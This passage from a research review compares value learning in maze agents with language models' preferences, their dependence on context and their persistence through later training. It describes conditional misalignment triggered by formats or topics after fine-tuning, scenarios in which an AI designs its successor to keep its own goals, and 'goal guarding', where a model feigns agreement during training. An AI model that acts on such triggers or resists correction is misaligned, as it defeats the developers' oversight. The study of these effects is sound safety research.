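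*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends the point to 24 models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these answers to 48.2–100% of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model. Two equal scores can represent indifference, but they represent "depends" poorly, because a model that gives that answer might choose decisively once it knew the circumstances.

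### More of the same thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model chooses an outcome over an unrelated statement at least as often when the outcome improves. This should hold almost automatically if a list of scores describes the model's preferences. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements.

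Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the sequences on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on scored highest, at 80.1%. But when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could recognise the improvement but did not consistently take it into account when comparing the outcome with something else.

This is a strict test, since one small dip among seven values counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. When they paired a case in which the model chose the outcome with one in which it did not, the equation gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. With the order of the versions shuffled, the figure was 66.4%. The predictive result matters more for A2 than the strict test does. It suggests that scores capture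 the broad direction of a model's choices but not the fine ordering.

The results also cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed the strict test on 25.3% of sequences, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because developers often train smaller models to imitate larger ones.

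Failures were most common on questions about religion and personal freedom, and least common on questions about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If so, some of the inconsistency is structured, and variables other than a single list of scores might capture it.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A maze agent has to walk to the object it chooses, but a language model can choose an outcome by printing one letter, so its choice may have little to do with what it does on longer tasks. Zhou and Ackerman therefore asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that had either a high or a low score for that model. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

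The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries from models told to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and their refusals. The scores thus seem to predict what a model selects or recommends better than how well it works, which leaves a serious gap in the comparison with mazes.

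### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a written map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square. The model reasoned about the map and made one move at a time. Its moves lay on a shortest path 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was evidently heading for the goal square and showed no sign of preferring a particular corner.

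The model also tended to go after objects it had not been asked to pursue. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected the key. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts.

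Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do so through rewards in the same game. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress. Nothing in the grid task rewarded collecting useless keys, so a forecast of this behaviour would have to take that text into account.

To find out why the model made mistakes, the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but they were vague about the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a different goal.

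That percentage is probably inflated, because in open areas two of the four moves often shorten the route, and even a wrong map will fit some mistakes by chance. There is also little evidence that the model uses this information to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues found that editing the activity in a single layer had no effect, and they had to edit every layer at once to change the model's behaviour. In the mouse's network, Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by changing one value.

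The biggest difference from the mazes is that this model read its goal in the prompt, while a maze agent's goal is in its weights. The model would presumably have headed elsewhere if told to, and this kind of dependence on context makes language models useful. The difficulty for A2 is that context also changes their preferences when nobody has asked for a change.

### The same choice in a different task

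Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured this effect using more than 1.2 million choices by five models. They asked each question both by itself, as earlier studies had, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They did not ask the models to play a different character.

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For each model and trait, they compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Greater capability did not make these preferences more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least.

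In another experiment, they fitted scores to 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of the categories stayed the same in every context, but rankings within categories changed considerably. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A forecast of which broad kinds of outcome a model favours could therefore still hold when the task changes, but a forecast of exact trade-offs probably would not.

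Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar weakness in numerical answers. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and no single set of values could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own.

Fine-tuning can make the dependence on context much more extreme. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt also told it to write its answer as a Python string.

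The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. A developer who tested only with general questions would conclude that the model was safe.

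### Adding context to the equation

One score per option is not enough when a model's preferences depend on the task. Suppose a model chooses option A over B 88% of the time when it writes a news article, but 12% of the time when it writes a video script. If half the test questions come from each task, A and B get equal scores and the predicted probability is 50%, which is wrong for both tasks. Testing on held-out pairs from the same mix of tasks would not reveal the error, because the prediction would be right on average.

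The error can be much larger if the test leaves out one context entirely. If an aligned and a misaligned answer are treated as two options for the model trained on insecure code, the misaligned answer scores at least 5.5 points lower on the logistic scale for ordinary questions and about 1.2 points lower with the Python instruction. The instruction shifts the difference by more than four points, which is enough to turn an even choice into a near certainty.

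It doesn't help to add the same amount to every option in a given context, because the addition cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The context has to change how much each feature of an option counts. In the notation of latent policy gradients, with φ_x listing the features of option x, the value of x in context c could be

v_x(c) = φ_x · (a + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …),

where a holds the usual value of each feature, c_k is 1 when context feature k is present and 0 otherwise, and u_k describes how that context feature changes the values. With ten option features and 20 context features, this requires 210 numbers. If every combination of contexts had its own values, it would require more than ten million. The repair is therefore practical only if the effects of different contexts more or less add up.

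Trhlik and colleagues' results give some hope for this approach. Compared with its own average, each of their five models favoured the Global South more in video scripts and the Global North more when asked the question on its own. Researchers could measure a shared shift like this in some models and use it to predict others, as A4 requires.

But someone has to list the contexts first, and few people would have thought to include Python strings. The training data can help identify them, since training on insecure code led to a coding trigger and training on poisonous fish recipes led to a fishing one. A3 allows a forecaster to use this information, so conditional misalignment is a bigger problem for tests of finished models than for predictions from training history.

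The clues are sometimes less clear. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Afterwards, when a question used the answer format from training, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model identify itself as Hitler. The words the two instructions shared apparently mattered more than their meaning. With an instruction to be funny when role-playing, some copies of the model never identified themselves as Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers, although the copies differed only in their random seed. A forecast might be right about the average, as in the mazes, but badly wrong about the copy a developer releases.

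### Scores or personas

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models had learned "conditional personas", so the hidden variable may instead be the persona a model adopts. Under the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, usually a helpful assistant, though a prompt can still bring out another. Ajayi and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments linking personas to stable representations inside models, including the "persona vectors" that some researchers use to predict the effects of training.

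Personas could explain many preferences with few variables, because a change of character would alter many of them at once. This would account for both the breadth of emergent misalignment and its dependence on context. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence of this structure, although they were studying political bias. They asked a language model to answer as various American politicians. Its policy scores as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its scores as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its scores as Donald Trump. When they summarised the scores for 150 policies in two dimensions, the main one separated left from right. Changing the name in the prompt therefore shifted many preferences along a simple axis. However, this was explicit role-play, so it does not show that the same happens when a model writes a video script.

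Researchers can measure scores from choices alone, without first deciding which characters a model contains. Scores yield definite predictions and have passed held-out tests on dozens of models. As internal evidence for scores, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single direction in models' activity that tracks support or opposition across 30 topics. Persona explanations are more flexible, which is a weakness unless someone specifies the personas in advance, because researchers could otherwise attribute any surprising answer to a new character.

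The two views are compatible if each persona has its own scores. The probability of choosing A over B in context c is then

P(A over B | c) = Σ_k q_k(c) σ(s_k(A) − s_k(B)),

where q_k(c) is the probability that persona k is active and s_k gives that persona's scores. Such a model can look incoherent even if every persona is perfectly consistent. Suppose three personas are equally likely and rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. No single list of scores can reproduce that cycle, but three lists can. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this approach with choices between jokes and between people in moral dilemmas.

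Latent policy gradients can represent a limited kind of persona, which could appear in the similarity matrix SSᵀ as a group of traits that rise and fall together. Brown, Young and colleagues hope to find personas in language models this way. But their method gives each agent a single list of values, which training changes for every situation at once. Describing a model that is harmless in conversation but misaligned in Python requires at least two lists and a rule for which of them each training example changes.

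## Whether early values survive later training in language models

In the mazes, a value learned in the first training stage survived a second stage that did not reward it, and a feature shared by both goals slowed the learning of a new one. Language models go through more stages, and developers often use the later ones to correct the results of earlier ones. Later training can therefore contradict an early preference instead of just leaving it unrewarded. The maze results on persistence cover only unrewarded preferences, whereas the most detailed experiment on language models covers later training that contradicts the preference.

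### Opinions in measured doses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on controlled mixes of political and social opinions. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and kept those on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair they built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each set for Democrats and Republicans had 2,500 examples, made from 25 rewordings of each of 100 questions. The researchers kept another 100 questions for this pair out of training.

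They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths. Every path began with SFT, because the base models could not yet answer in the required format and nearly always picked the first option. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO.

The main measure is an agreement score. For the party questions, it is the number of answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each party's majority equally often.

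On average, all five paths produced models whose preferences exaggerated the mixture in the training data. For Llama on the party questions, the score was 13.8 points further from an even split than the mixture was after SFT alone, and 17.9 points further after SFT followed by DPO. With GRPO as a third stage, the exaggeration was only 0.2 points. Some of the exaggeration comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most probable answer, so a model that gives the Democratic answer with a probability of 60% would score as if it always gave it. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank, especially for SFT, but did not disappear. Preferences also moved in the expected direction on questions outside the training set, though by less, so the models had learned more than the answers to specific questions.

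### Removing a preference

To test whether early values survive later training, Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make eleven versions of Llama whose Democratic agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then applied a final training stage with each of the eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT erased the starting preference. Every version reached an even score when the final mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever it had learned before. DPO preserved much more of the starting preference. A balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started, and the all-Republican version needed about 70% Democratic answers to become roughly neutral. GRPO did not shift the all-Republican version at all, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. It brought the all-Democratic version to neutral only when at least 80% of the rewarded answers were Republican.

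Old preferences were hardest to remove on the training paths that used both DPO and GRPO. When GRPO came last, four of the eleven Llama versions, five Qwen versions and eight OLMo versions could not reach an even score with any final mixture. When DPO came last, this was true of three Llama versions, seven Qwen versions and no OLMo versions. On the paths with only one of the two methods after SFT, at most two versions of each model could not reach an even score.

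This comparison is biased towards finding persistence on the longer paths, because every stage before the last used the starting mixture. A Republican-leaning model on a three-stage path had gone through two rounds of Republican training before training on the opposing data began. The result therefore combines the effect of the methods with the effect of repeated training on the starting mixture.

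All these final stages contradicted the old preference on the same questions where the model had learned it. The closest maze equivalent would be a second stage in which the old object is present but earns no reward, and the fitted maze equations predict that the old value fades in that case. They therefore don't explain why preferences survive DPO and GRPO.

### Why DPO keeps what SFT erases

The two loss functions explain much of the difference. Suppose a share q of the examples favours the Democratic answer, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike. The SFT loss is then lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer with probability q. This minimum does not depend on the model's starting point, so a balanced set of examples leads to an even split.

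The DPO loss depends on how far the model has moved since the stage began. Let d be the change in the log-odds of the Democratic answer over the Republican one. A pair that prefers the Democratic answer adds −log σ(βd) to the loss, and a pair that prefers the Republican answer adds −log σ(−βd), where β is a constant. The average loss is lowest at

d = (1/β) × log(q/(1 − q)).

With a balanced set, q/(1 − q) is 1 and d is zero, so the loss is lowest when the model stays where it was. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that setting, a model that gives the Republican answer 99% of the time must move by 4.6 to become neutral, which requires a q of about 61%. The all-Republican version needed 70%, which is roughly similar, although the formula assumes that training runs until the loss is as low as possible.

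### When all the samples agree

GRPO has a different obstacle, which is that the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are the same, whether they are right or wrong. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each question. The program picked one group's answer as the target, scored all eight against it, subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation. Identical answers all get the same score, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each.

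If a model gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight samples in a group will contain that answer about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so only about one group in thirteen provides any training signal.

The arithmetic is close to that of the maze model, whose gradient contains the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). Let p be the probability that a sample earns the reward, and let f be the share of the eight samples that earn it. With two options and an all-or-nothing reward, one group pushes up the log-odds of the rewarded answer in proportion to √(f(1 − f)). Without the division by the standard deviation, the push would be proportional to f(1 − f), which averages ⅞ × p(1 − p). Since p = σ(v), this average is the maze factor times a constant. With the division, the push still shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, but less sharply. The last two columns of the table show the push as a percentage of its size when the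 answers are evenly split.

| Share of the more common answer | Groups of eight with identical answers | Average GRPO push | Maze factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 43% | 45% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The real situation was probably worse, because Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even likelier. A 99% preference between two options then becomes 99.86%, and in about 99% of groups all the answers are the same. Three passes through the 2,500 party examples would produce roughly 85 mixed groups out of 7,500.

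The maze factor and the GRPO calculation have the same form but describe opposite situations. In the mazes, a shared feature inhibits a new value because the agent already succeeds, so p is close to 1. The all-Republican model stays Republican because it almost never produces a response that Democratic rewards favor, so p is close to 0. Similarly, in the experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model with too small a chance of producing a film quotation never learned to produce it.

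The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) also contributes little to inhibition in the fitted maze equations. The agent in the earlier worked example, trained on red diamonds, gives its first red cross a value of 0.60. At that value, σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is only 9% below its maximum, while the ceiling factor, 1 − τv, has fallen by 42%. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO has no such ceiling. Real maze agents succeed more often than the fitted equations predict, so a shortage of failures may matter more for them than it does in the equations. Even so, the presence of this factor in both equations is not evidence of a shared cause.

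### Reversed preferences come undone

Two models can have the same agreement score after different training histories. To test whether the history still matters, Liu and colleagues tried to change the preferences of 297 versions of Llama. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers on the model's preferred side that switched to the other party's majority answer.

One intervention halved the change in weights from the last training stage. In models trained in two stages, this flipped 59% of answers when training had gone from Republican to Democratic, and 48% when it had gone the other way. When both stages favoured the same party, the rates were 0% and 1%. This difference is partly expected, because halving the update that reversed a preference moves the model back towards the old one. Still, the results show that half of that update was often too little to maintain the new preference.

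A fairer test retrained each model on 40 examples with the other party's answers. On two-stage paths, this flipped 35% to 37% of answers in models whose preference had been reversed, compared with 20% to 26% in models whose preference had never changed. On three-stage paths, it flipped 62% to 83% in the first group and 25% to 28% in the second. Models returned to an earlier preference more readily than other models adopted a new one. Qwen and OLMo showed the same pattern.

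Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that told the models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, these prompts flipped 58% of answers from those that had been neutral after both stages, but only 2% to 6% from those whose second stage had reversed the first. A developer who tested a corrected model only with adversarial prompts would therefore conclude that it was stable, even though a little more training could restore the old preference.

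Preferences also passed from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had opinionated versions of Llama answer questions about arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models leaned toward their teachers' opinions for every combination of path, dataset and student, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Training on another model's output could therefore introduce old preferences that appear nowhere in the description of the pipeline.

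### Which stage sets a value

Liu and colleagues decided in advance which stage would teach each opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead used popular training sets and observed when values changed. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and regularly asked them 550 open-ended questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

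Most of the change in the model's stances came early in supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and the shift was nearly complete after 9% of the stage. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, but each also moved the model towards its most common stance. Among the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

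Preference training on two widely used datasets then changed these stances very little. This is weak evidence of persistence, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differ mainly in style and length. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. With this new data, PPO still moved Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by no more than two points. DPO raised it by 53 points when the new data agreed with the leaning from SFT, but moved the model only partway toward the new stance when they disagreed.

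But SFT does not always set the values. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested published checkpoints from two training pipelines for 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. The base models gave heads and tails nearly equal probability, as a neutral predictor would, but many finished chat models gave more probability to whichever side led to the harmless task.

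In the Instruct pipeline, this bias was near zero after pretraining and after SFT, then jumped at DPO. The Think pipeline, which trains models to reason at length, used the same sequence of methods but never developed the bias. Nguyen suggests that the preference data are a likely reason, since the Instruct data rank chat answers, whereas the Think data contrast strong and weak reasoning. The two pipelines also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. But the explanation fits Bhatia and colleagues' result, because in both cases a stage changed values when its data distinguished between them. If it is right, forecasting a model's values requires knowing what each stage rewards, as the maze method does, and not only which training method was used.

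The same checkpoints show persistence that closely resembles that in the mazes. After DPO, the Instruct model went through reinforcement learning that scored answers by fixed rules, and the bias stayed the same or grew, depending on the prompt format. The measure is indirect because it concerns what the model expects a user to write. But across six other chat models, the bias was generally stronger for pairs of tasks where the model stated a stronger preference for the harmless one.

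Later training can also change a preference that its data doesn't cover. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B lost its small bias towards harmless tasks, and the sports and financial versions developed a bias towards harmful ones. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, changed least. In the maze equations, a value that the second stage doesn't involve can change only if features are confused with each other, so to explain these results the equations would have to treat bad financial advice and harmful tasks as similar.

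### What pretraining leaves behind

The maze agents had no equivalent of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

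The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI can design its successor to follow its developers' goals or to preserve the AI's own. On questions about subjects the synthetic documents covered, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples and 51% for the model trained on bad ones. The good examples also lowered the rate on subjects that no synthetic document covered, from 40% to 6%.

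All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on more than two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. This is the same kind of persistence as in the maze agents, since the safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse by users and included little about deception or power-seeking by AIs.

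The model trained on bad examples does not fit the pattern. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, the model kept an ability to recognise such behaviour but lost the tendency to choose it. The maze equations cannot represent this, because their variables describe only how much an agent values each feature.

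The good examples also did not have to come early. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many examples spread throughout base training. With one run per condition, the difference may be noise. Either way, the late examples still had an effect after post-training, so whether a value survives may depend more on the kind of training that taught it than on how early it was taught.

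*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested an intermediate case in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, using the pretraining objective, and then fine-tuned copies on either general assistance or coding data. The score on a test of moral reasoning about animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the general assistance data. After the coding data it was 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score.

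Seawell and colleagues argue that training on general assistance uses the same internal representations as the values, while training on code mostly uses different ones. This would limit the comparison with maze agents, because in mazes a second goal left old values largely intact whether or not it shared a feature with the first. But the test may partly measure style, since training on code also raised English scores on a broader test of moral reasoning from 58.0% to 71.9%, and programming exercises are unlikely to teach moral reasoning. Training on code did not reliably protect the value. With GRPO, the version trained on code scored only 30.3% on a multilingual set of animal questions, on which the starting model would have scored about 44%.

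### Causes of persistence that mazes lack

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's tiny effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and stances did drift further when they weakened the penalty. But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because old preferences still survived when Liu and colleagues set it to zero in GRPO. In DPO, Bhatia and colleagues found more drift with a larger β, although the formula for d implies that a larger β should hold the model closer to its starting point. This may be because the size of the gradient is proportional to β early in a DPO stage and their runs ended well before the loss reached its minimum.

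Early preferences may also survive because later updates are small. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT that was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. SFT may therefore have erased old preferences partly because it changed the weights more, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the loss function. Learning rate does not explain every difference, since DPO and GRPO used the same one. DPO reversed the all-Republican model when 80% of the preferred answers were Democratic, while GRPO failed even with 100%. GRPO's larger batches may account for part of that gap.

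Reinforcement learning may also make behaviour harder to change. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained to show beneficial traits with the original model before that training. After harmful fine-tuning, the original model's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.46, while the score of the model trained to show beneficial traits fell by 0.07. The paper does not establish whether the beneficial traits caused this difference or whether any large amount of reinforcement learning would have had a similar effect.

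A model that recognises it is being trained might pretend to agree so that it can keep its existing preferences. Tice and colleagues discuss this possibility, which they call goal guarding.

Any of these could make an early value persist without the mechanism in the mazes, where an old value lasts only because later training does not push against it. A language model that keeps an early preference is therefore weak evidence that the maze equations hold for language models.

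### Maze findings with and without a counterpart

The evidence best supports the view that early values survive later training. Differences that arose in pretraining lasted through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), and a preference learned in DPO lasted through reinforcement learning. In the exceptions, models were trained on bad advice in a narrow domain or on general assistance, so a value may not survive even when the later data don't address it.

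The DPO runs that amplified a leaning from SFT partly match the strengthening seen in the maze agents, but those runs repeated the same opinion, whereas the maze agents met an old feature in a new object. There is also similar but incomplete evidence that training order matters. Under GRPO, Liu and colleagues' models often kept the preference from their first stage even when the last stage opposed it, but the two stages used different methods. Reversing the order of the opinions while using one method throughout would be closer to the maze comparison, and when that method was SFT, the later opinion won.

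None of these studies directly tests inhibition by a shared feature. Such inhibition requires two overlapping goals, so that an old preference alone can earn the new reward. Democratic and Republican answers to one question exclude each other, so a model can only trade one for the other. The nearest hint is that GRPO exaggerated the mixture least when it came after DPO. But DPO had left the models so confident that their samples rarely differed, which would slow later learning by GRPO even without a shared feature.

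The training methods give some reason to expect inhibition. When an answer has probability p, SFT pushes up its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and GRPO roughly in proportion to p(1 − p). Both pushes nearly vanish if an old preference already makes the model give the right answer 99% of the time. For example, if a model already declines a dangerous request because it avoids controversy, training on that request would do little to teach it to care about the danger. At the start of a DPO stage, the push is β/2 whatever p is, so inhibition should be weaker there. These predictions come from calculations for a single choice, and it is unknown whether they hold in a network that represents thousands of overlapping reasons.

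## Whether a language model's generalisation can be predicted before training

Assumption A3 requires a forecast from training information alone, and A4 requires that forecast to hold for pipelines nobody has run. In the mazes, the forecast relied on SSᵀ, a table of similarities that determines how much training on one object raises the value of another. For a language model, the table would have to cover values such as frankness and kindness. A developer would need to forecast, for example, whether training a model to give franker feedback would also make it less kind or more willing to discuss dangerous subjects.

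In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Andy Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects and then tried to predict them. They are not the team that trained models on survey opinions.

### One value at a time

They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as avoiding a preachy tone, preferring reversible actions and giving honest feedback on creative work. They then trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time.

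For SFT, another language model wrote 5,000 prompts and answers that demonstrated the value. For DPO, the team searched existing preference data for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better, and used 4,000 pairs per value. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough pairs. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the team first put each one through a neutral SFT stage, after removing any example that touched on the 66 values.

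The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. A language model judged how well each response supported a given value. If a is the average score for that value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the generalisation score is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives a G of −0.5. The results for each of the eight combinations of model and training method form a matrix of 49 trained values by 66 tested values.

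The average G for the value a model was trained on ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the combination. Training also had large side effects on other values. When the team trained Qwen3-8B with DPO, the average G was 0.33 for the target value, and the average absolute G was 0.18 for other values.

### Five ways to guess the matrix

Each of the five predictors turns a value into a list of numbers. It predicts that training on one value will raise another more if their lists are more alike, as measured by the cosine between them.

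- **Description embeddings** come from a separate model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It reads only the definition of the value.
- **Behaviour embeddings** use the same separate model, but it reads answers that support the value and answers that oppose it. The predictor is the average difference.
- **Weight steering** briefly fine-tunes the base model towards the supporting answers, does the same for the opposing answers, and subtracts one set of weights from the other.
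- **Persona vectors** are the average difference in the base model's internal activity between supporting and opposing answers.
- **Gradient directions** show how DPO on those answers would push the model's internal activity, without carrying out the training.

Andy Liu and colleagues scored each predictor by its rank correlation with the matrix, leaving out the effect of each value on itself. The best activation-based predictors reached about 0.45, and the description embeddings reached 0.05. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.45 means the predictor puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time. At 0.05, it does so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

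Behaviour embeddings were much better predictors than description embeddings, even though both come from the same model. Examples of a value in action therefore contain information that its definition lacks. Predictions of side effects made from the values' meanings alone may miss this information.

The team also computed persona vectors from the actual DPO training pairs. This barely improved the predictions and made those from gradient directions worse, although a forecaster might expect the training pairs to be the most informative data available. The team's explanation is that answers written to support or oppose a value differ more clearly than real preference pairs do.

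### How symmetric are the effects?

Similarity between two values is symmetric, so a predictor based on it works best if training on A changes B about as much as training on B changes A. To find the limit for such a predictor, Andy Liu's team compared each matrix with a symmetrised copy of itself and got a correlation of about 0.89. This result fits a similarity-based account like the maze method. It is also well above 0.45, so the right features for describing these values are apparently not yet known.

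However, the ceiling makes the matrix look more symmetric than it is. Symmetrising usually means averaging each cell with its mirror image, so every cell makes up half of its own prediction. If the correlation between cells and their mirror images is r, the ceiling is

√((1 + r)/2).

A matrix with no symmetry at all would score 0.71, and a ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an r of only about 0.58. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

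Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether the effect of strengthening trait A on trait B predicts the effect of strengthening B on A. They strengthened each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, in three models and measured the change in the other traits. Their methods included system prompts, SFT on 50 examples, and GRPO. The correlation between the effects in the two directions was 0.56 under GRPO but only 0.18 under SFT. For example, SFT for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardised units, while SFT for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by just 0.08.

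Unequal effects can be consistent with the maze method, because its formula divides the similarity between two objects by the trained object's similarity to itself. With the simplified equations, training on red diamonds gives a red cross a value of 0.60, while training on red crosses gives a red diamond 0.42. But self-similarity varies by no more than a factor of two among the training objects, and the effects in the narcissism example differ by a factor of seven. The maze equations could explain a difference that large only if the model had much more left to learn about one trait than the other.

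General drift is harder to fit into the maze equations, which have no term for a change that happens regardless of the goal. Hunter and colleagues predicted how SFT would change a trait from the average change in that trait when they trained the same model on other things. The predictions correlated at 0.58 with the observed effects, even though they took no account of which trait was being trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was strongly towards the model's own base version, as if almost any fine-tuning removed some of the character that post-training had given it.

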